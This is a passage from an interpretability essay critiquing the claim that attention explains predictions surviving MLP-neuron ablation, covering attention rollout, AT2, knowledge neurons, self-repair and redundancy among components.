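| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The attention sink at the first position does not depend on what the token there means. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models form the sink within two transformer blocks, and the first position's vector becomes "semantically vacuous". A heatmap that highlights the first word of a prompt may therefore give no information about that word.

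Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found that a few "super neurons" in the MLP layers help cause the attention sink by greatly amplifying the difference between the first token and the rest. Some of the most conspicuous attention weights in a language model therefore depend partly on MLP neurons, which makes it harder to attribute a prediction to one kind of layer alone.

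### Combining the layers with rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to recover word-to-word influence by following the weights back through all the layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, to represent the part of the stream that each position keeps. It then multiplies the layers together:

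R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ · · · A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾, with A⁽ˡ⁾ = ½W⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I

Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.6 to position 3 in layer 2, and position 3 gives a weight of 0.5 to position 1 in layer 1. Rollout halves each weight, so this route contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the influence of token 1. The total influence is the sum over all such routes.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The paper measures how the prediction changes when each word in turn is replaced with a placeholder. The last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout raised it to 0.71. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT tested on film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose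 from 0.09 to 0.13.

Rollout ignores vector lengths and leaves out the MLP layers. It also ignores the output, so it gives the same result for every candidate token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models it will favour early tokens unless this is corrected. *AtMan* (2023) tests such a model on SQuAD, a question-answering data set, and reports a mean average precision of 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for a method that alters the attention and observes the effect on the output.

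Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found a further problem with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. As they multiplied in more layers, the rows of R grew more alike, so rollout assigned nearly the same influences to every position. They use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, and caution against interpreting its scores as causal effects or faithful attributions.

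### Replacing the weights with constants

All these methods assume that the attention weights a model computes for a particular input matter to its prediction. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested this assumption with a transformer version of the uniform-weights test from 2019. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that average in place of the head's own weights for every input. They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six English tasks. They trained a small classifier on top of each model, with and without the constant weights, and didn't retrain the model itself.

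Scores fell by 8% on average relative to the original models when every head used constant weights, but barely fell when only the half of the heads that depended least on the input did. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* mentions similar earlier results from 2019, in which making many heads' weights uniform hardly changed performance.

The results for RoBERTa-base show what the average conceals.

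| Task | Original weights | Constant weights | Heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant attention weights made the model much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, but no worse at labelling parts of speech. In finding names, constant weights lowered the score by only 0.03, while removing the heads' output lowered it by 0.35. The heads helped with that task mostly by moving content between positions, and much less by adjusting their weights to each sentence.

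Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations based on attention weights "might not be crucial for models' success". The experiment supports this only in part. Their classifier combines vectors from all positions and layers, so it can do some of the mixing itself, which is probably why sentiment classification still scored 0.80 with no working heads. The models also lost more on predicting masked words, the task most of them had trained on. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task, not to a greater need for attention. Models that performed better to begin with also lost more. All six were encoders, which read the whole text at once, and they were small by present standards, so the 8% is a poor guide to today's left-to-right models.

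### Calibrating the weights against ablations

Averaging the heads gives an idle head as much say as a useful one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let ablation experiments determine how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, estimates how much a source s, which may be a token or a sentence of the prompt, influenced a model's response:

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

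The sum runs over every layer l and head h. Attnₗₕ(s) is the weight that the head gives to s while the model generates the response, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient, which is the same for all prompts.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example prompts and ran 32 ablations on each. In each ablation, they blocked all heads from attending to about half of the tokens, chosen at random, and recorded the new probability of the response. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens predicted these probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response takes less time than a single run.

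In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers that the shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances the model had to compare. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 highlights words related to the answer.

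Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly evaluated AT2 on summarisation and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for every response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

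This is the strongest evidence here that attention weights carry faithful information about a transformer's predictions. It also suggests that simpler uses of the weights fail because the useful signal is in particular heads and averaging dilutes it. The scores have limits, some of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Because the scores add up token by token, they miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination. And if a model gives similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog", it will probably attend to the evidence for both, whichever word it writes.

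AT2's scores also indicate which parts of the prompt mattered, but not which components, such as neurons or heads, used them. Hiding a token changes everything the model computes from it, in the MLP layers as well as the attention layers. A head can have a large coefficient because its weights predict influence well, without being the main cause of that influence. The same limits apply to *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses a similar approach for images. It describes each image region by the average attention from every head, 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, and uses them to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. The training examples include only correct answers, so the estimates may be less reliable when the model makes a mistake.

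### From weights to outputs and layers

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared attention weights and head outputs as ways to find heads that a model can do without. They tested twelve methods of spotting inactive heads in 14 language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some methods used attention weights, such as a high average weight on the first token, and others used the length of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they set the outputs of the heads flagged as inactive to zero and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

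On average, more than 12% of a model's heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best indicator of an inactive head was the length of its output compared with other heads in its layer, which ranked among the top three indicators in 13 of the 14 models. Relying on first-token weight alone would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also spread its weight over several tokens that all have tiny value vectors.

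It is also a mistake to assume that a head with an attention sink is inactive. Kiya and colleagues counted sinks at the first token in 99% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the 14 models. If all those heads were inactive, the model would hardly use attention at all. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero can still add a good deal to the residual stream with the remaining 0.1.

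A head's attention weights don't measure how much the head adds to the residual stream, and a layer can still do most of its work when those weights are held constant. Evidence about the weights therefore can't establish what the attention layers contributed to the predictions that survived when Yu and colleagues switched off neurons.

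## The experiment that switched off nearly all MLP neurons

Yu and colleagues found the predictions that survived while testing a method for ranking MLP neurons by importance. They took the method from earlier work on "knowledge neurons". Their result is hard to interpret without knowing what the ranking measures.

### How to score a knowledge neuron

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that MLP layers store facts and that a handful of neurons express each one. They gave BERT-base sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. They looked only at the position of the missing word, which left 36,864 neurons to rank for each sentence, 3,072 in each of the model's 12 MLP layers.

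Let w̄ be a neuron's normal activation on the sentence, and let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when one fixes this neuron at w and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The neuron's score is

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα ≈ (w̄/20) · Σₖ P′(kw̄/20), with k running from 1 to 20

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which P changes with the activation. This technique, integrated gradients, raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way.

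The "Nobel Peace" model, whose numbers are invented, shows why the steps are needed. If "Prize" and "treaty" are the only candidates, a lead of 3.5 gives "Prize" a probability of 0.97. Zeroing neuron A cuts the lead to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The exact integral gives neuron A a score of 0.35, which is the difference between the two probabilities, and the 20-step sum gives 0.33. Neuron B, which pushes towards "treaty", gets −0.01. Using only the gradient at the normal activation would give neuron A a score of 0.09, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when the activation changes slightly.

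The exact score always equals such a difference, since integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

score = P(w̄) − P(0)

The ranking therefore puts first the neurons whose individual removal would lower the answer's probability the most. It measures what a neuron adds when all the others are in place, rather than what it could do alone.

Dai and colleagues identified the neurons for a fact by scoring neurons on several paraphrases of it and keeping those that scored highly on most of them, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. In a small editing test, Dai and colleagues altered the write directions of about four neurons to make the model give a different answer.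 The new answer became the model's top choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

Researchers disagree about whether such neurons store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, call the idea "at best, an oversimplification". Using the same method on grammar, they found one BERT neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Zeroing the neurons they found shifted the probabilities substantially but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that can describe a singular noun but more often goes with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge, and that the rest of the model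 determines the final choice. Meng and colleagues had proposed that a middle MLP layer retrieves a fact and a later attention layer copies it to the output, but Niu and colleagues found no such clear division of roles for many facts. Dai and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that changing a more widely spread fact would require manipulating more neurons. A group of neurons can thus change a probability substantially but rarely change the answer, and Yu and colleagues count only changed answers in their experiment.

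### Three small models and two ablation tests

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to compare neuron attribution with instance attribution, which traces a prediction back to influential training examples. They fine-tuned each of three open language models, OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, on three tasks. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in millions of parameters.

- AVeriTeC is a fact-checking data set by Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*. The model reads a real claim with evidence from the web, and labels it as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence.
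- MNLI is a large data set for natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 of its 393,000 examples.
- CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five candidate answers. The model scores each candidate separately, together with the question, and picks the highest. It gets no reference material, so of the three tasks this one relies most on what the model already knows.

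On the test sets, the models were right 70% to 72% of the time on AVeriTeC, 63% to 72% on MNLI and 44% to 53% on CommonsenseQA.

For each test example, Yu and colleagues ranked the neurons by integrated-gradients score. To test sufficiency, they kept the top neuron and set the rest to zero. To test comprehensiveness, they set the top 100 to zero and kept the rest. As a control, they repeated both tests with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, averaged over three runs. A faithful explanation should have a high percentage in the sufficiency test and a low one in the comprehensiveness test.

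| Model and task | Only top neuron kept | Only random neuron kept | Top 100 zeroed | Random 100 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, AVeriTeC | 88.00 | 87.00 | 67.80 | 99.93 |
| OPT, MNLI | 88.80 | 88.77 | 94.99 | 99.77 |
| OPT, CommonsenseQA | 81.90 | 81.93 | 100.00 | 99.34 |
| Pythia, AVeriTeC | 77.60 | 77.80 | 99.84 | 99.93 |
| Pythia, MNLI | 86.21 | 86.23 | 99.82 | 99.90 |
| Pythia, CommonsenseQA | 65.27 | 65.30 | 99.84 | 99.65 |
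| BLOOM, AVeriTeC | 70.60 | 69.80 | 68.80 | 99.80 |
| BLOOM, MNLI | 82.42 | 82.31 | 94.69 | 99.89 |
| BLOOM, CommonsenseQA | 76.00 | 75.92 | 99.67 | 99.48 |

With a single neuron left, between 65% and 89% of predictions survived.

### The random-neuron control

Yu and colleagues write that the models "still perform astonishingly well given only the one most important neuron". In the control, the models did just as well with a neuron picked at random, which changes what this result means. On MNLI, OPT kept 88.80% of its predictions with the top-ranked neuron and 88.77% with a random one. The top-ranked neuron did better in five of the nine cases and worse in the other four, by at most one percentage point.

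Keeping one random neuron out of thousands is almost the same as keeping none. The sufficiency figures therefore measure how often a prediction stays the same without the zeroed neurons. They are no evidence for the neuron that was kept, and only weak evidence against the ranking. The score measures what a neuron adds while the others are working, so there was little reason to expect the top neuron to preserve a prediction alone. A fairer test would have kept the top 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and compared each set with a random set of the same size. Yu and colleagues report sufficiency for one neuron and comprehensiveness for 100, so the two tests don't evaluate the same explanation.

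The comprehensiveness results are more favourable to the ranking. On AVeriTeC, zeroing the top 100 neurons changed 32% of OPT's predictions and 31% of BLOOM's, while zeroing 100 random neurons changed at most 0.2%. On MNLI, zeroing the top 100 changed about 5% of predictions in both models, again far more than zeroing random neurons did. The method clearly found neurons that mattered in these four cases, but it failed in the other five. In Pythia, zeroing the top 100 changed less than 0.2% of predictions on every task, and on CommonsenseQA it changed fewer predictions than zeroing random neurons did in all three models.

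Puzzlingly, zeroing 100 neurons changed 32% of OPT's predictions on AVeriTeC, but zeroing all except one changed only 12%. This is likely because the ranking selects neurons that push towards the predicted label. Zeroing only those leaves the opposing neurons active, and they can then change the prediction, whereas zeroing nearly all the neurons removes both groups. The "Nobel Peace" model behaves in the same way. Zeroing neuron A alone cuts the lead of "Prize" to 0.5, and zeroing neuron B as well raises it to 1.0. If this explanation is right, a prediction can survive the loss of nearly all neurons even though some of them strongly influenced it.

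### What a constant answer would score

A high survival rate would mean little if the ablated model gave the same answer to every question. Its survival rate would then be q, the share of the original model's predictions that gave that answer.

Yu and colleagues don't report q, but their accuracy figures limit how large it can be. Suppose a share s of the examples truly have the label. The original model can be right on at most all of those, plus all the examples to which it gave some other label. So

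accuracy ≤ s + (1 − q), and therefore q ≤ s + 1 − accuracy

Most claims in AVeriTeC are false, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that 61% of claims in the development set and 62% in the test set are refuted. MNLI is much more balanced. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the dataset, always giving the most frequent label is right at most 36.5% of the time. The next table compares the upper limit on q with the share of predictions that survived when only the top neuron was kept.

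| Model | AVeriTeC: upper limit for a constant answer | AVeriTeC: survived | MNLI: upper limit for a constant answer | MNLI: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 86% | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Pythia-410m | 92% | 78% | 74% | 86% |
| BLOOM-560m | 89% | 71% | 65% | 82% |

The AVeriTeC limits are based on the development set, which has 500 claims. Nearly all of the survival figures are multiples of 0.2%, as expected for a set of that size. With the test set's figures, OPT's limit would be 90%.

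On AVeriTeC, the ablated Pythia and BLOOM models could have produced all their surviving predictions by calling every claim "refuted", and OPT could have produced nearly all of its own that way. They may not have done so, because the limits assume predictions as skewed toward one label as the accuracy allows. Still, the AVeriTeC results can't show that the ablated models were using the evidence.

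On MNLI, always giving the same answer can't explain the result in any of the three models, so they must still have responded to differences between the inputs after losing the neurons. This doesn't require sophisticated processing. The paper that introduced MNLI reports a baseline that adds up the word embeddings in each sentence, ignoring word order, and compares the two sums with a small classifier. Trained on the full data set, it was right about 65% of the time, slightly better than Pythia's 63%. The surviving predictions may therefore depend largely on which words occur in the two sentences.

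CommonsenseQA has no fixed labels, and the model scores each candidate without seeing its position in the list. Always choosing the same position should therefore match the original prediction about 20% of the time, the same as the accuracy *CommonsenseQA* (2018) reports for random guessing. The survival rates of 65% to 82% are well above that.

But a prediction can survive ablation and still be wrong, as about half of the original answers on CommonsenseQA were. Yu and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy after ablation. If the 18% of OPT's predictions that changed had all gone from correct to wrong, its accuracy would have fallen from 53% to 35%. The survival rate alone can't rule this out, so it is poor evidence about whether the model kept its knowledge.

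### One MLP layer or all of them

In their preprint, Yu and colleagues describe zeroing all neurons "within the MLP layer" except one. They don't specify whether this means one layer or every MLP layer in the model, or whether they zeroed the neurons at every token position or only at the last one, where the classifier makes its prediction.

The code doesn't show whether the experiment also switched off neurons at earlier positions in the prompt. The only repository listed for the published version by Yu and colleagues is *knowledge neurons*, a general library that reproduces the method of Dai and colleagues and extends it to left-to-right models. For those models, the library uses the last position of the prompt by default. If Yu and colleagues kept this default, the neurons at earlier positions stayed on, but the link doesn't show which setting they used.

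The amount of the model left intact differs greatly between the possible readings. OPT-125m has 12 layers, so a 100-token text has 1,200 combinations of layer and position, each with its own 3,072 activations.

| What was zeroed, apart from the one neuron | Share of OPT-125m's neuron activations |
|---|---|
| One layer, last position | 0.08% |
| One layer, every position | 8.3% |
| Every layer, last position | 1% |
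| Every layer, every position | Almost 100% |

If Yu and colleagues zeroed a single layer, the neurons in the other 11 layers still worked. The high survival rate would then show that the model can do without most of one MLP layer, but would give no particular reason to credit attention.

If the experiment zeroed MLP neurons in every layer but only at the last position, the 1% in the table understates the damage, because the classifier depends directly on that position. But neurons at earlier positions could still process the claim or the two sentences, and the attention layers could carry the results to the last position. A prediction that survived would then depend on attention to move information, and possibly on thousands of neurons to produce that information.

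The model would have almost no MLP neurons left only if the experiment zeroed them in every layer at every position. Attention would then be a much more plausible explanation for why 82% to 89% of MNLI predictions survived. But it would be surprising for a network trained with those neurons to work so well without them, which is some reason to suspect that the ablation was narrower.

The terminology also leaves some doubt about which neurons were removed. Yu and colleagues use the name "MLP classification layer" for the classifier they added on top of each model, whose gradients they used to find influential training examples. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), a written version of a keynote by one of the three researchers, mentions this layer immediately before the result about removing neurons. The scoring method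 and the discussion of transformer blocks both suggest that the neurons were in the transformer's own MLP layers. If they were in the added classifier instead, the experiment would have removed none of the neurons this debate is about.

### The step from neurons to attention

Yu and colleagues explain the surviving predictions in one sentence: "We ascribe this phenomenon to the attention layers within the Transformer blocks." They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter in support and recommend that future work develop attribution methods for attention.

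In their more cautious conclusion, they hypothesise that the neurons fall short because of "the importance of the attention weights for encoding knowledge", and leave the question for future work. Augenstein remained cautious in the 2026 keynote: "We hypothesise that this might be due to the importance of attention weights". The keynote again cites Wiegreffe and Pinter, and reports no new experiment on the point. Anyone who cites the 2024 paper as finding that attention explains the surviving predictions is therefore claiming more than the researchers do.

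The explanation also changes between the two statements, from attention layers to attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter used "attention weights" to mean the shares that a model computes anew for each input, which can't store knowledge between inputs. An attention layer's learned matrices can store knowledge, and researchers often call learned parameters "weights" too. If Yu and colleagues meant the matrices, their hypothesis makes sense, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments are not evidence for it. If Yu and colleagues meant the computed shares, the citation is more relevant, but "encoding knowledge" is the wrong description.

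Augenstein adds that the result contradicts the assumption that MLP neurons hold most of a model's knowledge, but this is difficult to establish from these tasks. Dai and colleagues asked a pretrained model to supply a missing fact, whereas in AVeriTeC and MNLI the input contains most of the relevant information and the model chooses one of a few labels. A model could keep choosing the same label after losing many of its stored facts. CommonsenseQA is a better test of stored knowledge, but its survival rates are reported without the accuracy figures that would show whether the knowledge survived.

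Yu and colleagues inferred the role of attention from the fact that it was still active, but the token embeddings, the MLP biases and the fine-tuned classifier were active too.

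## Whether a surviving prediction shows that attention produced it

Written out in full, the reasoning that led Yu and colleagues to credit the attention layers needs four premises.

1. The prediction survives with the MLP neurons switched off.
2. Something that is still active must be producing it.
3. The only other candidate is attention.
4. Whatever produces the prediction without the neurons also produced it in the intact model.

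If all four premises are true, the attention layers produced the original prediction. The last premise is easy to miss because an experiment on a damaged model is being used to explain the intact one.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The first is doubtful, since the ablation may have left most of the neurons active, and some of the surviving predictions may come from a model that gives the same answer whatever the input. Even if every neuron was off at every position and the predictions still depended on the input, the conclusion would follow only if nothing but attention could have produced them and the damaged model worked in the same way as the intact one.

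### What else was still active

The last token's embedding starts in the residual stream at the last position and reaches the classifier without passing through any layer. Only attention heads can move the other tokens' embeddings to that position, but the embeddings may already contain the information about what each word means.

The MLP biases also remain, since OPT, Pythia and BLOOM all have them. They are the same for every input, so by themselves they can only favour one label. That may be enough on AVeriTeC, where many claims are false, but not on MNLI.

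Yu and colleagues also trained the added classifier together with each model for five epochs. The classifier can't get information from other positions, but it can make good use of whatever information reaches the last one.

Suppose the second sentence of an MNLI example contains the word "nobody", and most training examples with "nobody" are contradictions. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 25 tokens, it delivers 4% of the transformed embedding of "nobody" to the last position, and the classifier may have learned to associate this with contradiction. The prediction would then survive without any neurons, and attention would be necessary for it. But the attention weights would be the same for every word. The evidence would come from the embedding, and the classifier would map it to a label, so it would be odd to say that attention produced the answer.

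If the ablation was narrower than this, neurons in other layers or at earlier positions are candidates too.

### Components that compensate for a loss

The damaged model may also work differently from the intact one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, an effect now usually called self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads by comparing the direct contribution that each ablation removed with the resulting change in the correct token's score. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for part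 of the loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 Small on the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name-mover" heads that help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
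|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct name over the other name | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The lead fell by only 0.28, so the three heads seem to account for about 11% of it. But when Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the lead fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, or about 33%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

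A yes-or-no test would show that the model still prefers "Mary" after the name mover heads are ablated. Someone reasoning by elimination would then credit the remaining heads with the original prediction, although those heads contributed much less before the ablation.

Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that wake up when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing wakes up. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry much of the verdict. They then changed the signal from these core neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of other components further along. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution of a component r was close to a straight line:

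E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict and −1 when it is fully reversed. The slope γ_r is fixed. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always counteracts the core signal, but does so less as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 points in the intact model. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core signal, well beyond its normal range, the neuron shifted to supporting the verdict by 3.9 points.

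I think Ahmad and colleagues are probably at least partly right. The backup heads in the "Mary" example already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed anything, so they weren't entirely dormant. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another in ordinary runs, several times on nearly every token. But Ahmad and colleagues tested their law mainly on one task with a one-word answer, and only seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small followed it.

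The argument about attention doesn't depend much on which account is right, because on either one a component can support a prediction after an ablation without having supported it as strongly before. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the component may even have opposed the prediction before the ablation. These experiments removed heads, layers or a few neurons, so they don't show that attention heads compensated when Yu and colleagues switched off nearly all the neurons under study. But they do show that one can't assume the heads didn't compensate.

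### Why zero can mislead in both directions

Ahmad and colleagues also show why it is hard to know how much an ablation has removed. Take a pair of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. If a neuron's activation is a on the true statement and a′ on the false one, the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 carries no information about which is which. Replacing the activation on the true statement with a value v gives a signal of strength

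λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

Suppose that a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 4/(−2) = −4. This adds evidence that the statement is false, four times as strong as the false statement itself would provide, rather than only removing the evidence that it is true. If the verdict changes, the neuron will look more important than it is.

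Now suppose the activations are 1 and −3. The midpoint is −1, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × (−1)/(−4) = 0.5. Half of the evidence remains, so the neuron will look less important than it is.

Yu and colleagues set thousands of neurons to zero at once, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel out. Zero is an ordinary value for a single neuron in OPT, because its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, but it is not ordinary for all of them to be zero together. Later layers then receive input unlike any in training, which may disrupt predictions that didn't depend much on the missing neurons. On the other hand, McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token, so zeroing those layers can help a prediction survive.

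Checking only whether the prediction changed can also miss large effects. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues replaced a single neuron's activation with the one it has on the opposite statement. The correct verdict's lead, summed over the true and false statements of a pair, fell from 7.78 to 3.67 on average. That is a very large effect for one neuron, but because the average lead was still positive, a yes-or-no test would miss it in many cases.

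### Two components that can each produce the answer

Redundancy is a problem even if ablation removes exactly what it should and no other component compensates. Suppose a model has to complete "Paris is the capital of", and earlier layers have already brought "Paris" to the last position. A late attention layer copies "France" from an earlier position, where other layers have stored it. Neurons in a late MLP layer respond to "Paris" by promoting "France". The rest of the model puts "Italy" ahead of "France" by 1 point.

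The table gives the lead of "France" in two versions of this model, again with invented numbers. In the first, the attention layer and the neurons each add 2 points. In the second, either one alone adds the full 4 points, and having both adds no more.

| Attention layer | Neurons | Lead if the contributions add up | Lead if either is enough | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | +3 | +3 | "France" |
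| On | Off | +1 | +3 | "France" |
| Off | On | +1 | +3 | "France" |
| Off | Off | −1 | −1 | "Italy" |

A prediction that survives when only the neurons are switched off didn't necessarily come from attention, because it may also survive when only the attention layer is switched off. The same reasoning would then credit the neurons and treat attention as irrelevant, which contradicts the first conclusion. Neither test shows which component produced the prediction. Only switching off both, and seeing the prediction fail, shows that it needed at least one of them.

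Measuring the lead helps in the first version, where each ablation reduces it by 2 points, but not in the second, where each leaves it unchanged. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the second arrangement an OR gate and argue that it is the main reason standard methods leave important components out of circuits. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on every measure that considers one component at a time in the intact model, including activation, gradient and the effect of ablation.

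One can detect the redundancy by comparing the joint loss with the separate losses:

interaction = loss(both) − loss(attention) − loss(neurons)

The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 in the first version and 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 in the second. The name movers and their backups also have a positive interaction, since removing both sets did more damage than the separate removals combined.

Another option, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to combine ablation with a test that runs the model on an altered input and restores the original activations. In the "France" example, restoring either component brings the answer back, so this test finds both. However, it can miss components that work only together, which ordinary ablation finds easily.

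Yu and colleagues ablated neurons but not attention, so they have results for at most two of the four rows. In their discussion of limitations, they recommend studying how MLP neurons and attention heads interact. Their results support that recommendation much better than they support the conclusion that attention produced the surviving predictions.

### The same test applied to attention layers

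If a prediction that survives the removal of neurons counts as evidence for attention's role, the same reasoning should favour the neurons when a prediction survives the removal of attention. Several researchers have removed attention layers, mostly to reduce the compute needed to run models, and found that models often do well without many of those layers.

Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, skipped either the attention layers or the MLP layers in the last third of Llama 2, without retraining. They report that with 66% of the network kept, performance fell by 1.8% when they skipped attention layers and by 13.1% when they skipped MLP layers. Their tables show a smaller drop from skipping MLP layers: 10.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 10.3 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The gap between the two kinds of layer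 is large either way.

| Benchmark | 7B: intact | 7B: attention skipped | 7B: MLP skipped | 13B: intact | 13B: attention skipped | 13B: MLP skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 53.1 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.6 | 77.0 | 52.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 56.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.8 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
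| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.6 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| Average | 54.3 | 52.5 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 56.8 | 48.2 |

Averages for other models are similar. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.697 without eight of its attention layers, and to 0.534 without eight of its MLP layers. A Llama model's accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.681 without eight attention layers, and to 0.619 without eight MLP layers.

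If we applied the 2024 reasoning for crediting attention to these results, we would credit the MLP layers instead. I don't think we should, because the reasoning is no better in this direction. But anyone who accepts it for Yu and colleagues' three small models needs a reason to reject it here.

An MLP layer in Llama 2 7B has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer, so removing one of each isn't an equal test. The last MLP layer may also be a special case. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that removing the last attention layer from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, from 7.60 to 7.65. Removing the last MLP layer instead raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this MLP layer effectively belongs to the step that turns the stream into token scores.

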